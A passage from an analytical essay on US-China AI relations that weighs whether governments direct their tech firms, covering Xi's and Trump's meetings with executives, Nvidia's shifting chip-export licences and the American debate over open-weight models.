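Most foreign analysts read Xi's meeting with Chinese tech leaders as a message to Chinese business. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) called it a "symbolic" end to the regulatory crackdown, most of which officials had stopped years earlier. The Edge Malaysia's *Xi voices support for Jack Ma, China private sector chiefs* reports that Xi promised to abolish unreasonable fees and fines and to level the playing field. Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders* describes supporting moves by other official bodies, including the Supreme People's Court, at almost the same time.

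Xi's earlier meeting with private entrepreneurs, in 2018, is a reason for doubt. China Economic Review's *Xi Jinping to bring large CEO delegation on Washington trip* (2026) dates the start of the crackdowns on technology, education and property to 2020, less than two years after that meeting. About ten weeks after the later meeting, the legislature passed a law on promoting the private economy. A law constrains a government somewhat more than a speech does, though the party also controls the courts that would have to enforce it.

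The companies also lent prestige to the state. China Policy's *Xi chairs symposium on private enterprise* notes that DeepSeek had already lifted confidence and that Chinese shares in Hong Kong had been rallying since January, and suggests that the symposium was meant to capitalise on this. If so, Xi wanted Liang to be seen there because Liang had succeeded.

There is some reason to treat a leader's praise as a command in China, because his approval can have some of the effects of an instruction even when he gives none. Officials who were deciding that spring whether to adopt DeepSeek's models could take a hint from footage of its founder in the front row at an event with Xi.

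### Investment figures over dinner

On 4 September 2025 Trump gave a dinner for 33 guests from Silicon Valley, including Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Tim Cook of Apple. *Meet all 33 Silicon Valley power players at Trump's high-profile tech dinner* (Smith, 2025) lists them all. Musk, who had fallen out with Trump by then, did not attend. Trump asked each company in turn how much it was investing in the United States, and PBS recorded answers of $600 billion each from Zuckerberg and Cook, $250 billion from Sundar Pichai of Google and up to $80 billion a year from Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Only Nadella gave an annual rate, so the sum of these figures would not be a meaningful measure of an American AI plan.

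Zuckerberg later told Trump, "I wasn't sure what number you wanted." A foreign listener might confuse the announcement with the investment. Trump's question prompted the figure, so the state in a sense directed the announcement, but nothing suggests that he prompted the investment, which Meta needed for its own reasons.

The Irish Times' *Big Tech bosses court favour with Trumps at White House dinner* (2025) saw the dinner, and the executives' support for an AI education scheme led by Melania Trump, as signs of an industry hurrying to "curry favour". The companies had something to gain. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Basks in Tech Leaders’ Spending Vows at White House Dinner* (2025) quoted Trump telling them that his administration was making it very easy for them to get electricity and permits. If they were buying access, the companies were influencing the government, and an observer who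 assumed that the president was directing them would have the direction of influence backwards. There had been little sign of companies influencing the government at Xi's symposium.

### The delegations of 2026

When Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the White House published a list of 16 chief executives who would join him. Cisco then said its chief executive could not go, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but later lists still included him, such as the one in Emirates 24/7's *Apple, Boeing, Citi, Tesla, Meta executives to join Trump's China trip* (2026). Without him, that list has 17 names. They include Musk, who also controls the AI developer xAI, and a Meta executive, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Bankers, aircraft makers and the head of a grain trader filled many of the places, so the delegation poorly represented the American companies building frontier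 AI.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was campaigning to sell more chips in China, is an example of how much observers will infer from one person's place in a delegation. He was not on the first list for Trump's trip to China, and Semafor relayed the explanation that the White House wanted to focus on agriculture and aviation. Two days later he boarded Air Force One during a stop in Alaska. Mealha (*Trump's China visit*, 2026) took his presence as a sign that chip exports would probably be central to the talks. Analysts could have drawn opposite conclusions about the American agenda on the Monday and on the Wednesday. Trump decides who flies on his plane, so the government made the choice to include Huang, but made it hastily.

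CGTN (2026) called the technology contingent "particularly striking". The Star's *Tech, EV and aerospace executives likely to join Xi’s US trip* (2026) reported that Chinese executives would probably accompany Xi to Washington in September to mirror Trump's team, though the plan might be "more about optics" than results. A source cited by China Economic Review said the delegation was partly meant to signal support for investment ties and give the White House some economic wins before the midterm elections. The Chinese government was deliberately using companies to send its own message. Xi's delegation would also have been more informative than Trump's because, as Taipei Times' *China to bring business execs to DC during state visit* (2026) notes, Xi rarely travels abroad with executives, whereas Trump does so whenever he can.

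The Chinese business delegation never appeared. *China leaves business leaders at home for Washington summit* (Gulf Times, 2026), an AFP report, counts 19 members of the Chinese party among the 134 people on the guest list for the state dinner on 24 September. ABC News' *Who was invited to China state dinner* (2026) lists them as Xi, sixteen other officials and two wives. The American guests included two people each from OpenAI and Google and the heads of Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD. Weissert's *Trump's state dinner for Xi features sea bass* (2026) reports that Altman signed autographs on his way in.

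*Trump Elevates Tech Titans at U.S.-China Summit* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Bloomberg as writing that Trump had almost treated the executives "like an extension of his administration". Jean-Pierre Cabestan of Hong Kong Baptist University told AFP that Trump had meant to show off American technology and AI and had succeeded. The seating suggests that trade was a second motive. According to The News International's *Inside Trump's Xi dinner* (2026), Musk, Huang, Cook and Lisa Su of AMD sat at Trump's own table, and all four represent companies that sell, or badly want to sell, in China.

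Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was absent from the state dinner. Guest lists for such dinners reflect who is in favour that week, and anyone in Beijing who used this one as a roster of the American AI effort would have left out the company whose model topped Artificial Analysis's ranking two months later. They would also have had to revise the roster within days, because Trump invited Amodei to dinner that weekend. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, took the invitation as a sign of thawing relations, and Talk 650 KSTE's *Anthropic CEO Meets With Trump After Missing State Dinner* (2026) confirms that the two men met.

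The absence of Chinese executives caused more confusion. Steve Tsang, who directs the China institute at SOAS in London, told AFP that Xi would have brought senior business leaders if trade had ranked very high among his priorities. But Beijing had wanted to bring them. Reuters' *China's Xi to visit Washington without CEO delegation, sources say* (2026) cites one source who said that the White House had other priorities, and another who said that American officials did not want companies they believed had links to China's military. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, blamed Chinese bureaucracy and visa trouble for executives in sensitive industries such as AI and chips. Several Chinese executives did reach Washington shortly before the summit, travelling separately from Xi, according to The Straits Times' *Tech titans mingle with Trump and Xi at state dinner* (2026). The experts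 in Ng's *Chinese brands are scarce on Washington's streets* (2026) were probably right to warn against reading too much into the absence. If Reuters' second source is correct, Tsang inferred Xi's priorities from a decision made by American officials.

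## Nvidia's chips for China and the reversals in US export policy

An American company needs its government's permission to sell advanced AI chips to China, so a foreign observer should be able to learn more about American intentions from chip sales than from a model release or a guest list. But between April 2025 and November 2026, the Trump administration stopped the sale of one chip, allowed it again for a share of the revenue, approved a much stronger chip, and then restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. Officials gave different reasons for these decisions. The Chinese government also obstructed purchases of the chips that Washington had approved for sale.

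### Chips designed around the rules

Nvidia, a US company, designs the processors that train most of the world's leading AI models. In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia kept the processing power of its A100 chip, cut the exchange speed from 600 gigabytes a second to 400, and sold the result in China as the A800. It made the H800 from the newer H100 in the same way. In October 2023 officials closed this loophole by dropping the exchange-speed test, so both chips then required a licence.

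Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about 2,400 on the regulators' measure of processing power, against a limit of 4,800. That made it poor for training. But Nvidia gave it faster memory than the standard H100, so it was good for inference, where the chip has to keep fetching the model's parameters from memory.

Nvidia made all three designs for commercial reasons, and they show that it wanted Chinese customers and would re-engineer a product to keep them. The US government's aims are less obvious, since officials wrote limits that allowed a weaker chip and then changed the limits once Nvidia had built it.

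### The decisions of 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need an export licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or connection speeds. Nvidia told investors that officials had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. The government issued no licences at first, so the requirement worked as a ban.

In mid-July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences after all. Cabinet members discussed the reversal freely on television, though Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, calls it quiet. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told CNBC that Nvidia would sell China only its fourth-best chip, and that the aim was to sell enough to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". He also linked the decision to a deal on rare-earth magnets. Scott Bessent, the Treasury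 Secretary, described the H20 controls as a negotiating chip the administration had used in trade talks in Geneva and London.

Lutnick and Bessent could both have been telling the truth, but their explanations imply different future policies. A government that wants to keep foreign developers dependent has to keep supplying them, while one that uses supply as leverage in negotiations may cut it off before the next round.

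Twenty security specialists, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote to Lutnick that month to oppose the sales, arguing that the H20 was a powerful chip for inference. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, also objected.

In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would hand over 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. He said he had asked for 20 per cent before Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, talked him down. He also called the H20 obsolete, which makes it hard to see why it had been a security risk in April. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the China committee, said that export controls "aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either" (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

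The largest step came on 8 December 2025, some weeks after Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea. Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25 per cent going to the United States. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power and more than three times the 2022 limit. Trump did not allow sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation, and said the arrangement would protect national security and support American jobs.

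Huang described the negotiation under oath to two congressional committees on 1 December 2026. According to Cameron, he testified that Trump first asked for 50 per cent, Huang suggested 15, and Trump then decided on 25. Huang's argument for selling to China has been consistent. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

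In the same interview with the committees, Huang said he was unfamiliar with the military uses of his chips and deferred to the government on them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The Republican majority wrote that summary to embarrass him, but deferring to the government is a reasonable position for a chip seller. It leaves the security judgement entirely to officials, and the part of the negotiation that Huang recounted was about a percentage.

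### Many approvals, few deliveries

The Commerce Department wrote the H200 decision into its rules in January 2026, allowing officials to consider applications case by case. The payment became a 25 per cent tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia had to bring them into the United States, pay the tariff and then send them on to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. The chips presumably had to take this route because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports.

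Officials then approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million requested, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Nearly 580,000 were H200s. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed his staff to move faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

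Approval does not mean that the chips were delivered, though. The released records cover December 2025 to May 2026 and are labelled "Approved, not shipped", as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out. On 14 July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

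Nvidia could not predict its own H200 sales in China. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that by late August the company had shipped its first H200s there but still forecast no data-centre revenue from the country. It then sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of roughly $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 chips. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. If both figures are right, Nvidia had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong stock as sold.

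### November 2026

Huang resigned on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Four days later the administration issued new rules on remote access, the renting of computing power over the internet. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could often rent one in Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese-owned firms. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned.

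According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. An agency rarely tells the public that other departments wrote its rule. Bessent had just accused Commerce of acting too late against Megaspeed. According to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026), Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Trump left that same day for a trip to Asia that would include a meeting with Xi.

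On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, but she did not explain why. Beijing's import limits, the new political risk in Washington and the board's own caution would each have been reason enough. An outsider therefore cannot tell who made the decision, even in a business that two governments license.

Huang returned six days later. Nvidia's chairman had said the previous week that the company would not rehire him, but Trump then publicly called for his return. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* describes administration officials spending a weekend on strategy and offering the company assurances. Investors had also pressed for Huang's return, and a petition supporting it had drawn more than 180,000 signatures, so Nvidia might have rehired him without Trump's intervention.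 Even so, the rehiring is the closest example in this story of an American company acting at the state's direction.

As of early December 2026, the November rule is in force, but the H200 policy formally remains in place. Nvidia has announced no new shipments, although its most effective advocate for selling to China is back in charge.

### Beijing turns down the chips

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let the H20 back into China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to monitor or disable a device. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to report their location. The lawmakers wanted to catch smugglers, but Chinese data centres would have reason to be wary of chips that Washington could track. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

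In August officials began asking Chinese companies why they needed the H20 when they could buy domestic chips, and a social media account linked to the state broadcaster called the chip neither advanced nor safe. In September the regulator reportedly told large companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product made for China, and by October customs officers were inspecting shipments at major ports for Nvidia chips. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to late October 2025, of which Washington's 15 per cent share would have been about $7.5 million.

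The H200, the better chip, got a similar reception. In January 2026, within days of the new American rule, Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told agents not to let it in. Beijing relented slightly in August, licensing the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland.

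That last condition suggests that fear of sabotage was not Beijing's main reason. A tampered chip would be no safer for ByteDance in Malaysia than in Shanghai, and probably less safe. Keeping the chips abroad makes more sense if the aim is to reserve the home market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers while still letting Chinese companies train competitive models. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher cited by Technopolis News, gives much the same explanation. The American rule of November 2026 then targeted the overseas data centres, so the same companies faced Chinese restrictions at home and American ones abroad.

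Some local officials did not follow Beijing's lead. A Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and other documents, republished as *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion* (2026), found over $3 billion of planned or completed computing projects built around restricted Nvidia chips. Some belonged to universities and to ventures backed by local governments. An American analyst who saw only the customs inspections would have thought China's policy was more uniform than it was.

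### Why an offer to sell looked like a hostile plan

Selling a rival something it wants usually looks friendly, or at least businesslike, but Lutnick said on television that the purpose of the sales was to make the buyers addicted. The word is especially charged in China because Britain fought two wars there in the nineteenth century to protect a trade that included opium. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that senior Chinese officials found the remarks insulting and that regulators had moved against the H20 partly in response.

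The Chinese suspicion is sound reasoning even without the insult. On Yoder's condition, an offer reassures only if a government with hostile aims would be reluctant to make it. By Lutnick's account, selling the H20 would help keep China behind, so a government seeking dominance would gladly have made the same offer, and the offer was therefore not evidence of goodwill. Washington had also cut off H20 sales in April, which showed Chinese planners the risk of depending on the chip.

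Beijing probably exaggerated the importance of Lutnick's remark. Bloomberg had reported in September 2024, ten months before he made it on CNBC, that Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20. The remark gave officials who already wanted companies to buy Chinese chips a strong argument for doing so.

### Five readings of American policy

Each of the explanations in circulation fits part of the record.

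| Reading | What it predicts | Steps that fit | Steps that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Limits tighten as chips improve | 2022, 2023, April 2025, November 2026 | H20 reversal; H200 sales |
| Managed dependence | A steady supply of second-rate chips, with the best held back | H20 reversal; H200 sold while Blackwell stays banned | April 2025; November 2026 |
| Revenue | Sales go ahead when the government gets a cut | 15 per cent share; 25 per cent cut | April 2025; November 2026 |
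| Bargaining | Controls loosen in exchange for Chinese concessions | July 2025, after the trade talks; December 2025, after the Xi meeting | The 2022 and 2023 rules, which offered nothing to trade |
| Nvidia's lobbying | Controls loosen when Huang has the president's ear | July and December 2025; perhaps November 2026, when he was out of office | April 2025, despite his access |

Managed dependence, the reading that the US allows chip sales to keep Chinese buyers reliant on American suppliers, does not explain the interruptions well, because a supplier that wanted customers to rely on it would not cut them off twice in two years. It is still the reading most likely to appeal to an observer who expects a rival to have a plan, because it treats the concessions as part of a strategy too.

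Revenue explains the form of the deals better than it explains the decision to sell. A quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, which the federal government spends in less than an hour. The government may have expected much more, since Huang put the lost Chinese market at about $100 billion a year, a quarter of which would be $25 billion. Cameron also reports that Trump has talked about the government taking a stake in Nvidia. If it did, foreign analysts would find it even harder to separate American security policy from the government's interests as a shareholder.

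Some critics suspect Trump of a private motive. He owns between $11 million and $55 million of Nvidia stock, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026), and Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, accused him of putting his own finances before national security. The White House says that outside institutions manage the holdings and that neither Trump nor his family can influence them.

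The timing fits the lobbying reading. AsiaOne says that the H200 decision followed months of pressure from Huang, and the November rule appeared four days after he resigned. But Megaspeed and the Republicans' midterm defeat had strengthened the case for tighter controls that month, and the rule stayed in force after Huang came back.

The simplest account that covers every step is that the United States had no single policy. Security officials wanted to limit Chinese computing power, Lutnick and Huang wanted sales, Bessent wanted leverage and later enforcement, and Trump liked making deals. Whoever had the most influence that month set the rule. This account predicts reversals, while the other readings mostly have to treat them as exceptions. If it is right, the chip record is weak evidence about whether the United States intends to dominate China through AI. The containment steps are some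 evidence of a wish to stay well ahead, though a government that only feared China's military would have taken them too.

### The next American statement

Some Chinese analysts recognize that several actors shape US policy. After the November rule, Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said that different American agencies have "different practices" and that China was being patient while Washington settled its policy, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). His ministry was harsher. It threatened countermeasures and warned that the restrictions broke understandings between the two presidents, but on 24 November it extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony. Zhou may have pointed to the agencies partly out of tact, to avoid blaming Trump.

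If Beijing thinks this way, it will give less weight to what a department announces and watch the president instead. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, told The Straits Times that China would find Trump's support for Huang "very reassuring", because it showed that the president believes in technology exports to China whatever others want. Trump did favour sales in July, August and December 2025. But he was also president when policy turned against them in April 2025 and November 2026, and his term ends in January 2029, so his preferences aren't a sound basis for a long-term investment.

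A Chinese company planning a data centre has to consider its chip supply over several years. If it puts the chance of Washington cutting off supply at one in five each year, the chance of four uninterrupted years is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. One in five looks too low, since Washington changed the terms on which Chinese companies could use Nvidia's chips at least six times between October 2022 and November 2026. Even a company that believed every American official was sincere would therefore want a Chinese supplier.

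A new promise of access would therefore change little in Beijing, even if the officials who made it were sincere. A new threat would also be less credible, because the April 2025 ban lasted three months and the government then took payment for lifting it. In Fearon's terms, nobody's hands were tied. Members of Congress complained about each concession but had not stopped any. Several bills would change that, including a Senate proposal to let Congress review licences for selling advanced chips to China. If it passed, a president who wanted to sell would first have to get past Congress, which would give Beijing more reason to believe a refusal but no more reason to believe an offer.

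## The American turn toward open-weight models

In March 2025 OpenAI promised to release an open-weight language model. On 23 July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for leading American open-weight models, and thirteen days later OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. American companies do not need a licence to publish a model's weights, whereas Nvidia needs one to sell China an advanced chip. Even so, Beijing could easily have seen the release as a company carrying out a government order.

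### What the White House and OpenAI said

The Plan discusses open models only briefly, in a passage reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Officials argued that start-ups could build on open models without depending on a single supplier, and that businesses could run them on data too sensitive to send elsewhere. They also saw "geostrategic value" in open models because these might become global standards. But they wrote that the decision to release a model was "fundamentally up to the developer". They recommended modest steps, such as improving the financial market for computing power and holding meetings to encourage small businesses to adopt open models. They did not recommend commissioning a model or paying a company to release one.

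Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) called the passage a surprise. It was surprising because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared, as reported in Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025). But the change in policy was smaller than it looked. A Commerce Department agency had already published a fairly positive report on open models under Biden, according to Interconnects, a newsletter on the subject.

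OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, under a licence that lets anyone modify and sell it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model nearly matched o4-mini, one of the company's closed models. In *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), published the same day, the company wrote that gpt-oss would help allies build AI "on US-led rails", described AI models as "a form of soft power", and said it had designed the new models "to align with US policy priorities".

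OpenAI had written about Stargate in much the same way. But it could not have designed, trained and tested two models in thirteen days, so the essay is poor evidence of why OpenAI built them.

### What OpenAI had already decided

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history over open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that a new approach was not the company's highest priority. In March, OpenAI told the White House that the country needed both open and closed models. On 31 March, Altman announced that the company would release an open-weight reasoning model in the coming months, and asked developers what they wanted from it. When gpt-oss came out, Goldman (2025) recalled Altman's "wrong side of history" remark in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*.

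Sam Altman postponed the release of gpt-oss in June. He postponed it again on 11 July, the week before it was due, saying OpenAI needed time for more safety tests. Without that second delay, gpt-oss would have come out about a week before the AI Action Plan.

The Plan therefore cannot explain why OpenAI decided to release an open model. It might have affected the date, but OpenAI had a commercial reason to choose early August, since it launched GPT-5, its closed flagship, two days later. The Plan clearly affected how OpenAI described the release.

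### Three explanations

If Washington led the companies to release open models, there should be evidence from before 31 March, such as a request from an official or a promised contract. No such evidence has become public. Meta's conduct is also hard to explain this way. Meta was the best-known American publisher of open models and had let anyone download its Llama models since 2023. But on 30 July 2025, a week after the government asked for more openness in the Plan, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

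The companies may instead have influenced the policy. OpenAI made its submission four months before the Plan appeared, and industry would have liked the final text, which praises open models without requiring anyone to publish one. Early White House drafts would help settle the matter, because if the passage was there before the companies wrote in, their lobbying cannot have put it there. The report from the Biden years suggests that some officials needed little persuading.

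The remaining possibility is that both reacted to DeepSeek. *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, from the Washington think tank R Street, credits R1 with reviving the national argument over open models. Altman's remark on Reddit, so soon after R1's release, fits this explanation well. OpenAI's internal plans from 2024 would be the best test, because DeepSeek cannot have caused a release that the company had already scheduled. Altman said in March that OpenAI had been thinking about an open model for a long time but had put other things first, which suggests that R1 raised the project's priority but did not inspire it.

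On the public evidence, DeepSeek probably explains most of the timing, and lobbying probably explains some of the Plan's wording. State direction isn't needed to explain either.

A government and a company that face the same foreign competitor will often do similar things at about the same time, without either instructing the other. To infer that the government directed the company, an observer needs to find something the company would not have done on its own, such as cancelling a profitable product or changing its schedule without a business reason. No such act is visible in the case of gpt-oss. OpenAI had already announced the model, so its release was about as likely without the Plan as with it and is very weak evidence about whether the government directed the company.

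### Who opened and who closed in 2026

American companies took different approaches after that summer. Nvidia kept publishing its Nemotron models and announced a third generation in December 2025. But Meta released its next flagship, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without downloadable weights. On 1 December 2026 Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which became the strongest American open model.

A company's business predicts its choices about open weights better than anything the White House wrote. Nvidia sells chips and Amazon rents out computing power, so both gain when customers have good free models to run. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and free models undercut their prices. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it could choose either policy, and it has tried both.

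The conflict became public in July 2026, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the American frontier. Some American officials reportedly considered banning companies from using Chinese open models. In Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argued that the heads of American labs would have little reason to lobby against open weights unless they saw a serious competitive threat. Mozilla promotes open source, and Krikorian was inferring a motive, but the inference is reasonable.

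*China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism". A year earlier, Ball had helped to draft the Action Plan as a White House adviser. His warning fits poorly with the Plan's passage on open models, and that mismatch is a reason to doubt that Washington steers OpenAI through him, as his career might suggest.

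In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted the government to review the safety of powerful models, both open and closed. Small companies still suspected him. Nearly 200 start-ups told Trump that banning Chinese open models would put hundreds of start-ups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026) in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*.

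On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published a letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights. Meta signed three months after releasing a closed flagship model. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. OpenAI soon did, and Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted it among 32 signatories. Amazon was not one of the original 25, but four months later it did more for American open models than most of the signatories had.

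The government didn't settle on a position either. By September it had debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that in early August officials told the companies that a new voluntary scheme for testing advanced models would exempt open ones. Two weeks later, Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House had left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security. Meanwhile, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

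### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. They had examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairmen made 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work.

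The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that companies adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. It also found that the United States "lacks a competitive open-weight alternative" at the price and performance customers want. According to Mozilla, seven of the ten most heavily used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, were Chinese models with open weights. If the Action Plan was an instruction to American industry, companies had done little to follow it in sixteen months.

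The chairmen went further about China, calling open release "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". The headline of the press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), describes China as trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. Howard Lutnick had used the same word to describe how he hoped Chinese developers would come to depend on American chips.

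China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have described how cheap exports could create lasting dependence. State funds and state-owned shareholders also support leading developers. This shows that Beijing favors open release and helps pay for it, but not that Beijing decided which models to publish.

A Chinese committee could build a similar case against the United States by quoting the White House on "geostrategic value" and OpenAI on soft power. That case would be weaker, because the US government did not pay for gpt-oss.

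### How far behind open models are

The chairmen also warned that the United States can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. They cited, for example, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American developer had reported in September that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April.

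Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far a model lags in general ability by counting back from the day its weights became public to the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
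| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

The gap grows between releases, so by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. That put the best American open model about three months behind the best Chinese one. Llama's position at the top of the table shows that an American company led in open models before anyone in Washington called for it.

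Other measures give different results. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public tests, which developers can more easily train for. It also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, whereas by Raschka's count R1 trailed by more than Llama had. None of these comparisons can include stronger models that labs may have but have not released.

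A foreign analyst could easily misread the timing of Ergo. Amazon published the weights eleven days after the chairmen had called for an American open-weight initiative, an even shorter interval than the one between the Action Plan and gpt-oss. But training a model of that size takes months, so Amazon must have started well before the report came out. It might have known what the committees were likely to say, but its cloud business serves a market dominated by Chinese models, so it could see without their help that customers wanted a cheap American model.

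### How Chinese commentators read it

Much of the Chinese commentary on the July 2026 dispute saw companies protecting their profits, whereas Jervis's hypothesis about centralisation implies that Chinese observers would see one American plan behind all this. In *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* ("An open letter that never mentions Chinese AI", 2026), a commentary on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), Wang Zhiyuan argued that the signatories were speaking for themselves and not for China, since many American start-ups would struggle without cheap models. He thought the closed labs had stayed away for commercial reasons too, because the letter recommended replacing expensive models with cheaper ones wherever possible. *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*, a report by 杨 for the financial site Wallstreetcn, likewise linked the absence of OpenAI and Anthropic to their closed products and planned share listings.

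State media took a similar view of Anthropic. A China Daily column was headlined *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026). In September the Global Times made the same argument about Amodei's calls for restrictions on China, in an article that People's Daily Online republished as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

This is weak evidence against the hypothesis. The American companies were quarrelling in public, which made a single plan hard to believe. State media also had a reason to prefer the commercial explanation, which let them dismiss a warning about China as a sales tactic. Journalists also do not necessarily think like the officials and military planners whose estimates matter most.

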